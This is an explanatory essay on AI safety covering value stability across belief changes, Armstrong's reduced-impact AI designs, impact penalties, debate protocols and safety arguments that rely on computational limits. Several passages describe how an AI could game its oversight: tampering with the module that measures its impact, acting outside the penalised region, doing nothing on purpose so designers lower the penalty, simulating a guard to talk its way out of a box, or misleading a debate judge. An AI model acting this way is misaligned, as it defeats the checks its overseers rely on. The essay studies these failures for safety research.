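*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) looked more directly at moral opinions, using two surveys, of 312 and 957 people, and a study that questioned 2,071 adolescents and young adults four times as they grew up. The researchers measured how much people cared about five moral concerns, including harm, loyalty and purity. Former believers were mostly between current believers and people who were never religious, but their religious past seemed to matter less over time. In The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, members of the team add that religion's lasting influence on values such as tradition and conformity was strongest among former evangelical Protestants. For benevolence, the difference between former believers and people who were never religious wasn't statistically significant.

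Political opinions seem to move much further. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples totalling 11,017 people from three countries. Former believers were more liberal than current believers and, in the pooled adult samples, also more liberal than people who had never been religious. Among 1,857 young people followed over time, leaving religion predicted a later shift towards liberal politics. A person can therefore keep much of their old generosity while changing their mind about how society should work.

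Some studies have found no lasting influence from a religious past. *Religious Pro-Sociality* reports an experiment in which 766 Spaniards played economic games for money. Two groups of non-religious people with different religious histories showed no significant difference in social preferences. Only 30 per cent of the sample, about 230 people, had no religion, so the comparison could easily have missed a small difference. A poster from April 2026, *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion*, reports a survey of 1,304 American adults that found no significant differences in cooperative values between current believers, former believers and people who had never believed.

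The poster counts against a lasting influence of religion, but it also suggests that values can survive a change of belief. If all three groups value cooperation about equally, people who leave a religion had no special religious form of it to lose, which is roughly what Wei Dai would have predicted. The result calls for some caution because only 20 per cent of the former believers said they had ever been deeply committed, and leaving may not have been much of a crisis for many of the others.

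### Experiments that weaken belief in free will

People who leave a religion choose to do so, and may have differed from other believers beforehand. Experiments on free will avoid this problem by choosing at random whose beliefs to challenge. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler gave some participants a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and others a passage from the same book on a different subject. In another experiment, participants read and thought about statements for or against free will. Those who had read the arguments against free will believed in it less and were more willing to cheat on a test.

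The result seemed to show that changing people's picture of the world could quickly make them behave worse. Later attempts to repeat it largely failed, including a series of five studies with 162 to 982 participants each.

*Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another.

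| Outcome | Average effect of arguments against free will | After correction for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Antisocial behavior and attitudes | +0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | +0.39 (not statistically significant) | 0 |
| Punishing others | −0.15 (not statistically significant) | 0 |

The arguments did change people's beliefs slightly. An effect of −0.29 means that about 61 per cent of the comparison group believed in free will more strongly than the average person who read the arguments. The effect was weaker when researchers measured belief after another task instead of immediately.

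The apparent effect on antisocial behavior came mostly from small experiments, while large ones tended to find none. We would expect this pattern if small experiments were more likely to be published when they found an effect. Genschow and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence of any effect on behavior, but they didn't claim to have proved there was none. Another of their tests found no clear evidence either way.

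Such small changes in belief would make even a real effect hard to detect. Suppose a fall of one standard deviation in belief raised cheating by 0.3 standard deviations. The average experiment would then raise cheating by only about 0.09 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

One effect that has held up is that people with a weakened belief in free will are less inclined to explain what others do by their character. Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017) reported it in *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, and another team replicated it in 2024. People could change how they explain someone's behavior without wanting anything different for that person.

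### How far does the comparison with people reach?

These studies give some evidence that values can outlast a belief they seemed to depend on. But none of the participants had to adapt to a new physics. A former believer still recognizes people and pain as before, and so does someone who has just read Crick. The closest human parallel is the discovery that people are made of atoms, but nobody measured what people valued before and after it.

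People also tend to change their beliefs slowly. The American studies followed young people for 10 or 11 years as they grew up, long enough for them to adjust one opinion to another. They had help from laws, and from families and neighbors who mostly agreed with them about how to treat others. Such support can fail. In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, young people who had left the church described fearing hell and rejection by their community before they began to adapt, but they still lived among other people. An AI might replace its whole model of the world at once, with nobody at its own level to point out a strange conclusion.

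The biggest difference may be that people who change their beliefs don't gain great new powers. Most people never have the power to push one of their values to an extreme. The charity experiment tested whether former believers would give away part of a small payment. It couldn't show what they would do if they could copy minds or redesign the human race.

People can reach extreme conclusions without any such power. When someone asked whether human values would reliably stay normal through a change of ontology, one commenter said no and cited two forum members who had developed so much compassion for suffering animals that they wanted to exterminate all animals except a few coddled pets. They had no means to do this, but an AI that followed the same reasoning might.

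## How did one safety design come to depend on physics and limited computation?

Armstrong's 2013 design was an attempt to make an AI safe without giving it good values. An AI that changes almost nothing can't do much harm, however bad its goal is, so its designers need to define "change" rather than "human" or "happiness". In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong defined change using a region of spacetime and a set of probabilities, so the design came to depend on which laws of physics are true and how well the AI can predict.

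### A paperclip that nobody will see

The AI works inside a box that contains any tools it could want. After one hour, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box, and a large cloud of antimatter gas moves chaotically around the box. Armstrong assumed that the AI could easily escape and spread across the universe if it wanted to. The bomb and gas are there only to erase the traces of small events, such as making a paperclip. Since nobody watches the AI or ever sees the paperclip, the design is useless as it stands. Armstrong wanted to know whether it was safe before he looked for ways to get useful work out of it.

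The box contains two AIs. The "master" can only write a program for the "disciple", which starts switched off. After 30 minutes, a random process, X, produces 1 or 0 with equal probability. If X is 1, the disciple receives the program and runs it; if X is 0, the disciple stays off. The master can therefore compare futures with and without an active disciple, without having to imagine that it didn't exist itself.

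The master's goal has two parts. U is 1 if the disciple builds at least one paperclip and 0 if it doesn't. R is a penalty for changing F, the part of spacetime that should stay as it would have been. F could be everything from two hours after the start onwards. The AI also has a module, P, that estimates probabilities. For each possible future of F, written w_F, the module gives one probability for the case where X is 1 and another for the case where X is 0. R adds up the differences:

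R = Σ | P(w_F | X = 1) − P(w_F | X = 0) |

The master tries to make U − R as large as possible, with R multiplied by a weight that the designers choose.

Armstrong made these assumptions about physics and prediction:

- General relativity holds, since the definition of F uses it, and the AI understands it.
- The AI obeys the known laws of physics and has no powers outside them.
- The AI can't "unravel chaos", which means that it can't solve chaotic equations accurately enough to follow the effects of a small event in the box through the gas.

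He also assumed that the AI can't predict X and can't directly alter U, R or P.

### What happens if an assumption is false?

Suppose F has only two possible futures, one rainy and one dry, and the weight on R is 100. A paperclip is worth 1 point, or half a point on average because the disciple runs only half the time.

| Situation | Chance of rain if X = 1 | Chance of rain if X = 0 | R | Penalty | What the AI does |
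|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Builds the paperclip |
| The AI predicts slightly better than assumed | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2 | Nothing |
| The AI can act outside F | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Whatever it likes outside F |

In the second row, R is 0.02 because the chances of rain and of a dry future each differ by 0.01. The penalty is larger than the value of the paperclip, so the master leaves the disciple's program empty. Armstrong called this "a great security feature", since an AI that turns out to be smarter than expected is more likely to do nothing.

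The third row is Shmi's objection about wormholes and copied universes. If F contains only what the AI could reach by ordinary travel lasting more than two hours, the AI might fill anything outside that region with paperclips. One paperclip is enough for full marks, but Armstrong agreed that building two makes it more certain that at least one exists. If one paperclip gives the AI a 99 per cent chance of success and a billion give it 99.9999 per cent, the extra paperclips are worth about 0.01 points. The AI has a reason to pursue even this small gain because there is no penalty for changes outside F, and a heavier weight would leave that penalty at zero.

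Armstrong also suggested that F could include everything in the universe except the box and the cloud during the experiment. This would cover distant places, though perhaps not a region of space that the AI had created.

Better prediction therefore makes the AI too cautious, while new physics may let it act where the penalty doesn't apply. A slightly smarter AI fails safely by doing nothing, but a much smarter one might be less predictable. Armstrong noted that X is random because the AI can't predict chaotic processes. An AI that became much better at prediction might work out in advance that X will be 1. The penalty would then compare the future with one that the AI thinks impossible, and it is hard to know what probabilities P would give.

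The designers might also lower the weight if the AI did nothing. Armstrong worried that an AI could do nothing on purpose to get them to lower it.

Another commenter pointed out that R can be small when an action has a small chance of an enormous effect. Suppose the only way to build the paperclip has a 1 in 500 chance of destroying the world. R is then 0.004 and the penalty is 0.4 points, which is less than the paperclip is worth, so the AI builds it.

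### Who measures the impact?

The AI can't directly change P, but it might do so indirectly with the tools in the box. A commenter, Elithrion, pointed out that it could make the module return zero for everything. R would then also be zero, and the AI could optimise the universe.

Elithrion proposed writing the goal in terms of the output of one particular program, P, so that the AI would gain nothing by tampering with the copy of P it uses for planning. Armstrong had mentioned a similar option in the post. Elithrion added that it would then hardly matter if the AI learned to predict chaotic systems, because the P that measures its impact still couldn't predict them.

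The formula suggests that this does not remove the assumption about computation, although it appears to. That is an inference from the formula, and neither Elithrion nor Armstrong drew it. Suppose the AI's planner becomes much better at predicting the gas, while the P in its goal stays the same. The planner finds a program for the disciple that will raise the chance of rain from 50 to 99 per cent. An equally good measuring module would calculate an R of 0.98 and a penalty of 98 points. The old P can't predict the gas, so it gives rain a probability of 0.50 with or without the program, and the penalty is zero.

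The same would be true if the planner had arranged something worse than rain. Better prediction paralyses the AI in Armstrong's version, but in Elithrion's it lets the AI affect the world in more ways that the penalty doesn't count. The old P might not even be able to interpret the program it has to assess, since a more capable planner wrote it.

### Could a computer unravel chaos?

Small errors in predicting a chaotic system grow exponentially, which limits how much a better computer helps. If errors double every second, an AI that measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely can predict only about ten seconds further ahead. Armstrong's assumption is therefore better supported than a simple guess about how fast computers will become.

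But people can be wrong about the limits of prediction. Meteorologists have long thought that detailed weather forecasts can't be useful beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until the results matched the actual weather, and the improved forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days. But they needed to know the later weather to find those starting conditions, and nobody has shown that forecasters could find them in time.

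AI weather models may also do well because they leave out much of the chaos. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on coarse data can predict large patterns without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors. It compared versions of Pangu-Weather that advance the forecast by 24 hours or 1 hour at a time. The 1-hour version behaved more like real chaotic weather, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

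Whether an AI can predict a chaotic system depends partly on what it is trying to predict. It might not need to track every particle of antimatter if some broad feature of the future depended on what happened in the box. Finding such a feature would make the AI more cautious under Armstrong's original penalty, but the AI could exploit the feature if an old P were fixed in its goal.

### Searching the future for traces

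In November 2013, Armstrong posted a new version, *Reduced impact AI*, which doesn't need antimatter. In its example, a comet is heading for Earth, and the AI has to supply the coordinates for a laser that can destroy the comet, then switch itself off. X is now the signal that turns the AI on, which has a tiny chance of failing.

The AI imagines a far more capable version of itself, with almost unlimited time and memory, examining a thin slice of the world 50 years later for evidence that the AI was ever on. If S is all the information in the slice, the penalty is the expected value of

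P(S | X) / P(S | not X)

where P now belongs to the idealised examiner. The real AI can't run this examiner, so it uses its own bounded module to estimate what the examiner would conclude. Suppose the slice can contain one of two records, each with a probability of 0.5 if the AI was off. If the AI's actions don't change those probabilities, the expected ratio is 1. If they change them to 0.9 and 0.1, it rises to 1.64.

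This avoids the worst problem with Elithrion's proposal, because the measuring module is more capable than the planner. But the AI still has to estimate the examiner's verdict with limited computation, and its estimate could be wrong. The new version also needs information to disappear. Armstrong noted that if the universe is deterministic, only noise in the data stops the examiner from working out the past perfectly. He also still assumed general relativity, partly to define the slice.

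One commenter suggested that the AI might run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to rebuild human society with false memories and catch the light that had left the solar system. He also liked the idea of making the slice thicker, so that the AI would have to leave no trace over a longer period.

The AI's answer must have some effect, or the laser would miss, so Armstrong's penalty exempts whatever the AI sends through one output channel. It compares the world in which the AI sent the coordinates with one in which random noise in a gas happened to produce the same message. The penalty therefore doesn't restrict the message itself, which Armstrong warned could be dangerous.

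The comparison also requires the AI to imagine something extremely unlikely. A commenter calculated that the chance of noise producing a particular 100-byte message is about 1 in 10^241. The AI might think it more likely that aliens had sent the message or that the AI itself was in a simulation. An AI that minimises its impact in that imagined world might not minimise it in ours. The commenter suggested asking for one bit at a time.

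### Billions of variables

In their 2017 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein kept the idea of an examiner but added other ways of measuring impact. One is to describe the world by billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI should leave the probabilities of their values about the same as if it had never been turned on. The hope is that it can't gain much power without changing some of those probabilities.

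This makes the design less dependent on correct definitions. If the "stock exchange" is just the signal on a certain wire, the variable still exists in a world without a stock exchange, even if the wire carries only noise. But Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that the AI's limitations make the approach easier, because an AI that can't predict a variable precisely will give it similar probabilities in both cases. They also warn that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values. The penalty has to stop the AI before it reaches that point.

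Their suggested penalty is the largest difference for any single combination of values, where the 2013 version added up all the differences. This can miss a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 possible combinations. Without the AI, the future will be one of the first 500, all equally likely, and with the AI it will be one of the other 500. The two futures have nothing in common, so the sum is 2, the highest it can be. The largest single difference is only 0.002. (Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of their measure might also work.)

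In case the ideal examiner always detects the AI, they also proposed giving the examiner random samples of the data and measuring how much it needs to notice the AI. An AI that has rebuilt the world should leave traces almost everywhere, while one that did very little should be harder to find. As printed, their R is the amount of data needed. This is larger for a better-hidden AI, so R would have to be reversed to work as a penalty.

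Choosing the weight remained difficult. The designers could start with a very heavy weight and gradually reduce it until the AI did something. But the AI might do nothing through a million reductions and then become dangerous at the next one. If any visible action has large effects, there may be no safe weight. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong had considered running a million such experiments so that society would pay less attention to each one.

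Another proposal uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each calculate one of the laser's two coordinates while assuming that the other is switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and can give the right coordinate without expecting any large effect, but the two coordinates together make the laser hit the target. As Armstrong explained in *high impact from low impact* in 2015, Alice might still create a second agent that behaves well if Bob is off and disastrously if he is on.

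Kosoy raised a more direct worry about physics in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). People who already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid can ask a safe system to solve the equations. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, even a "correct" coordinate may be dangerous, because it could influence the world through some route nobody intended.

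### Counting atoms

An ontological crisis can also break an impact measure. Arbital's *Low impact* considers a penalty for moving atoms away from where they would have been if the AI had done nothing. If the AI decides that there are no atoms, only quarks, the penalty becomes zero for every action. The AI would need a measure of distance between outcomes that worked in any model of the world, and nobody knows how to write one.

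The opposite can happen too. Suppose the penalty counts how many things an action affects. An AI with a simple model of the world may think that moving a cup affects only the cup and the table, so it behaves carefully. Later it learns that every movement has a tiny gravitational effect on everything it can reach. Every action now gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which action the AI chooses. Such an AI would be safe in training and become unsafe as it learned more.

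Chaos creates a similar problem. If any action will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, the AI may as well cause a hurricane where it wants one. Armstrong partly answers this by using the AI's own probabilities, because a planned hurricane is predictable and the side effects of moving a cup aren't. The objection on Arbital is that this confuses the world with the AI's knowledge of it, and so might allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

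Arbital also describes a proposed penalty, a fraction, that alarmed Yudkowsky because its denominator could get very close to zero. Armstrong's November 2013 ratio has a similar denominator. Suppose some record has a probability of one in a thousand if the AI is on and one in a trillion if it is off. That record alone adds a million to the expected ratio, so the AI would care about almost nothing else.

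### Impact penalties today

Researchers still work on such penalties, but they usually no longer ask the AI to compare entire futures. A common approach, attainable utility preservation, measures how much an action would change the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. It counts both increases and decreases, so it would penalise an AI for using new physics to gain power if the model used to measure its abilities included the new physics.

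In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replaced those abilities with scores from several independent evaluators. The AI chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, where Δ is the total difference between the evaluators' scores for that action and for a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The system raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it slightly after a harmless one. If the designers accept harm in 5 per cent of cases, each harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as a harmless one lowers it.

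In tests on software problems and text-based games, the rate of harm stayed close to the chosen target. This is a practical way to choose a weight, but the system has to learn from harm that has already happened, so it can't protect anyone from a first mistake that is too severe to recover from. If the evaluators give an action the same scores as doing nothing, Δ is zero and no value of λ can prevent the action.

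Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, made low impact the fourth of five ranked goals, below obeying people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. The penalty for impact depends on how the AI's beliefs about its future options change, so an effect it doesn't foresee adds nothing to the penalty. Nayebi also proved limits on how often such an agent would break its safety rules if it learned its goals imperfectly. These limits depend on the size of the agent's errors, which a discovery in physics could increase.

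Some of the old difficulties remain. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) described offsetting as an unsolved problem. An AI that has cured cancer might kill people to bring the death rate back to where it would have been, but we do want an AI to undo accidental damage. There is also still a trade-off between safety and usefulness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), researchers penalised language-model agents for doing favors that harmed an absent team. The rate of harm in situations designed to tempt the agents fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of requests they granted overall also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

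A modern version of F appears in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which counts a change as a side effect only if it affects listed parts of the outside world, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to other people. This is sensible for an AI that works through software, but if the AI found a way to affect something nobody had listed, the definition would not count that as a side effect.

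## Which other safety arguments assume limits on computation?

Armstrong's design needed an AI that couldn't calculate how a chaotic gas would move. Many other safety arguments assume that some calculation is out of reach, and they can fail in different ways depending on the reason.

Sometimes the limit is the amount of hardware in the world. Designers can usually see this limit change, since somebody has to build and power the machines. In other cases the problem is mathematically hard, so the work grows very quickly with the size of the problem and more hardware helps little. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of guessing it, so a billion times more computers would let an attacker guess keys only about 30 bits longer. However, a better method could remove the difficulty at once, on existing machines.

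As gjm pointed out, safety arguments also assume that machines compute reliably. Suppose a computer makes one undetected error in every 10^20 operations and performs 10^18 operations per second. It makes an error about every 100 seconds. A computer a million times faster, with the same error rate per operation, makes 10,000 every second. Engineers can catch errors by repeating calculations and comparing the results, but an unknown physical effect might disturb every repetition in the same way.

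### Shor's algorithm

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only if factoring large numbers is too hard for an attacker's computer. A computer can quickly multiply two 300-digit prime numbers, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that, in theory, a quantum computer could do it.

Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. If we divide the powers of 7 by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern has a period of 4. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For larger numbers, we also have to find the factors these neighbors share with the number, and some choices of starting number (here 7) don't work. The hard part is finding the period, which for a 600-digit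 number is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can combine many powers in one quantum state and use interference to find the period.

Shor used only known physics. Quantum mechanics was almost seventy years old, but most people had assumed that no physical machine could be vastly more efficient than an ordinary computer. So designers who assumed only that the known laws of physics were true could still have been wrong about what those laws let a computer do.

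RSA remains in use because quantum computers are still too small and make too many errors to break it. According to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum* (2026), some experts see a significant chance that a quantum computer able to do so will exist between 2029 and 2031. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first replacement standards in 2024. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, reports that 73 per cent of the human traffic on its network already uses the new kind of encryption. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) describes the timetable NIST set out in October 2026, which discourages the old methods after 2030 and prohibits them under its standards after 2035. Replacing them will not protect messages that attackers have already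 copied and stored in the hope of reading them later.

The new standards also depend on unproved assumptions. The main standards use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some of these problems whose running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, found no practical threat. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with the algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The algorithm's advantage grows with the size of each structured part of the lattice, and the standards fix that size at 256.

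NIST (2026) said three days later that it remained confident in its standards. It also plans to retire the old methods sooner, but gave no new dates (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break a system that relies on it.

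A more dramatic example came in October 2026, when two papers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on at most three true-or-false variables, can all be satisfied at once. It states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that OpenAI credited the proof to one of its models and said proof-checking software had verified it, but that outside experts had yet to review it. By November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treated the hypothesis as false.

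The discovery has had no practical effect so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that the family of methods it studies gains nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. A safety argument that depends on a problem being hard at one particular size could still hold after such a discovery, even if the general claim behind it is false.

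### Debates between AIs

Some proposals for supervising AI base their guarantees on computational complexity theory. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two AIs argue about a question in front of a human judge. Deciding whether White can force a win from some chess position might require examining more lines of play than anyone could. But if two perfect players disagree about it, they can play the game out, and the judge only has to see whether White wins.

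In the theorem behind the proposal, the judge is a computer limited to a polynomial number of steps, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method whose steps equal the cube of the size needs a million steps, while one whose steps double with each unit of size needs about 10^30. Irving and colleagues showed that such a judge could get the right answer to any question a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. The theorem assumes that both debaters argue perfectly, which may take an enormous amount of computation, so more powerful computers would make this assumption more realistic.

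In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem for weaker debaters called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater claims a 600-digit number is prime, splits the possible factors into a million ranges, and says none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent may know the claim is false, because computers can quickly tell that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But the opponent can't show the judge which range contains a factor.

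Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since published two protocols for debaters with limited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest debater needs only polynomial computation to beat a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. The answer must come from a calculation of manageable length that the debaters can break into steps, so the judge can check a disputed step.

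Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses arguments whose mistake nobody can find. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability, and the prover chooses an estimate to dispute. Giving probabilities lets the estimator express doubt about an argument without knowing exactly where it fails. An honest prover also needs an argument whose conclusion would still hold if these probabilities changed slightly, and the million ranges do not provide one.

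| Protocol | Judge's computation | Honest debater's computation | Dishonest debater's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Polynomial | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Much less than the debaters' | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Limited | Comparable to the opponent's | Comparable to the opponent's |

A discovery could most easily undermine the premise that the two AIs have comparable power. Suppose an argument consists of two claims, one of which is false, and finding out which one requires a factoring method as fast as Shor's. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 50 per cent. If only the prover has found such a method, it can choose the true claim and correctly object that 50 per cent is too low. It could then win the exchange even though the argument as a whole is false. If both AIs have the method, this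 advantage disappears. Training copies of the same model against each other makes equal power more likely, but one copy could still find an idea the other missed.

All three theorems also assume that the judge answers small questions correctly. A debater with enough computation to model the judge in detail could look for wording that would lead that particular judge to the wrong answer. If it found any, the proofs would still be correct, but they wouldn't apply to that judge.

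### Can an AI afford to model people in detail?

The same worry applies to an AI in a box with a human guard. If the AI can't predict the guard well, it has to guess what might persuade them to let it out, and a suspicious guard can end the conversation after a bad attempt. With a detailed model of the guard, it could simulate a million conversations and then use only the one that worked.

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it might take to simulate a brain. A network of simplified neurons would need about 10^18 operations per second, a model of the cells' electrical behavior about 10^22, and a model that tracked individual molecules about 10^43. The fastest supercomputers passed the lowest of these figures in 2022. At that level of detail, the main obstacle is that nobody can scan a living brain well enough to fill in the model.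 An AI might also predict a person's behavior from their writing and past actions, without simulating their brain.

Abundant computation also raises a moral problem. Suppose an AI compares a million plans by simulating how 1,000 people would react to each. If the simulations are detailed enough to have experiences, the AI has created a billion short lives, some of them miserable, and ended each one when it had its answer. Bostrom called this kind of harm "mind crime". It could happen even if the AI chose an excellent plan, and a utility function that counted only events outside the computer would give it no weight.

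Designers who assume that such simulations need too much computation to run have no protection if that stops being true. Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 that an AI should have a test for computations that are definitely not people, and should run only those that pass. The test could return "don't know" as often as necessary, as long as it never passed a computation that was a person. Instead of relying on a limit on computation, this relies on designers knowing enough about what makes something a person to be sure the test is safe. Another proposal is to forbid the AI to model minds in detail. That would also make the boxed AI's private rehearsals harder, but the AI would be worse at understanding the people it was supposed to help.

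### Hypotheses with inhabitants

If an AI uses the universal prior, some of the programs that serve as its hypotheses might also contain intelligent beings. Arbital gives the example of a program that simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilization in it, and gets that civilization to predict what the AI will see next.

Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that the inhabitants of such a universe might try to influence predictions made with the universal prior. They could work out that somebody elsewhere was using the prior to make important decisions. They might then arrange for their own universe to output an accurate record of that person's observations, and change the output when a false prediction would serve their purposes.

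In an invented example, the true, straightforward hypothesis needs 800 bits to state our laws of physics and locate the AI's camera in our universe. A rival hypothesis that describes an inhabited universe needs only 790, because its inhabitants have already picked out observers whose decisions matter. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the rival starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the true one. Both predict the same observations until the inhabitants intervene, so no evidence before then can distinguish them.

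One safety argument assumes that real AIs can't run programs that simulate inhabited universes. A bounded version of AIXI considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. If more computation let it consider these programs, the inhabitants of the simulated universes might gain influence over its choices, even though its utility function was still good.

Designers could respond by assigning lower probability to long-running programs. A common version of this rule adds a one-bit penalty for each doubling of the running time, so a program that runs 10^20 times longer is penalized by only about 66 more bits. A harsher penalty might exclude the inhabited hypotheses, but it could also exclude the true one if simulating our universe takes a lot of computation.

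It is also doubtful that the inhabitants would succeed, because they would have to identify the AI and calculate its observations, and different civilizations might want different predictions. Nobody knows whether the true hypothesis needs more bits than its rivals. David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that the worry doesn't depend on the universal prior. Any reasoner that thinks it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to influence it has much the same problem.

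Arbital suggests limiting the hypotheses to models with a clear causal structure, in which designers could find the things they care about. Such a model could still describe a computer running some other program that has its own inhabitants. The restriction helps only if such descriptions are much longer than a direct description of the world.

### Goals that no machine can calculate

Some designs define the AI's goal in terms of unlimited computation. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would hold back where the wishes of these idealised people conflicted.

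In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to make a similar idea mathematically precise. He used recordings of a person to define that person's brain as a mathematical object. He then imagined the person in a simulated room with an unlimited computer and as much time as they needed to decide what the AI should value. The AI's utility function is whatever the person finally writes down.

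No real machine could run this process, so the AI has to estimate the result. It may be confident that the person would not ask it to exterminate humanity, much as a mathematician can know that an enormous number is even without writing it out. These designs depend on the estimate being good enough, or on the AI knowing when it isn't. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that people would, on reflection, rate some project at +10 points, and a 10 per cent chance that they would rate it at −1,000. The expected value is −91, so the AI doesn't start the project and keeps thinking. If it wrongly puts the chance of −1,000 at 0.1 per cent, the expected value is about +9 and it goes ahead.

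A discovery that made more computation available would improve the AI's estimates. New physics would also disrupt this goal less than a goal about atoms, since the person in the room could consider many possible laws of physics and decide what to value under each. But if the definition contains a mistake, for example because the person goes mad in the room, better estimates would make the AI follow the mistaken answer more closely.

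The definition of the brain is another weak point. Christiano's proposal identifies the brain by searching for simple programs that reproduce the recordings, and this search might also turn up inhabited hypotheses. An AI that tried to improve its estimate by simulating the person in the room could create the kind of mind that a test for non-people is supposed to exclude.

### Would the AI be safe if it could do anything?

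Ideally, a design's safety wouldn't depend on any of these limits. Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* proposes checking for such dependence by asking what the AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could choose any outcome directly. If it would cause a catastrophe, then only its limited knowledge and power were preventing one, and the designers should treat this as a bug.

He compared it to NASA finding that a rocket's engines would explode during a rare alignment of four planets. The engineers would still be concerned even if the next alignment were a century away. A program that fails in this case has probably handled some more general case wrongly. He had already used this reasoning in 2013, and it also implies that a design is faulty if the AI even searches for a way around its safety measures.

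The test allows an AI to fail safely by noticing that something strange has happened and shutting itself down. The AI doesn't have to make good use of unlimited power. A plan for programmers to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button assumes that they can react in time. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI pause itself whenever it gains an ability that nobody has approved. He also prefers listing permitted kinds of plan to listing forbidden ones, because new options then stay off limits until somebody adds them.

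Debate does badly without limits on computation. An all-powerful debater that wanted only to win could make the judge believe anything, so the AIs would need some reason not to want to win that way. An AI that used the universal prior with no limit on running time would be open to whatever influence came from inhabited hypotheses, meaning those that describe worlds with agents in them. A goal defined by idealised reflection could still work, but only if the definition were right, because an all-knowing AI would know exactly what the reflection concluded instead of estimating it.

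Pausing isn't a complete solution either, because the AI has to recognize when it has gained a new ability. A monitor that looked for extra hardware would not have noticed Shor's algorithm, because the algorithm was an idea. It is also hard to say whether an AI that has worked out half of such an idea already has an ability that needs approval.

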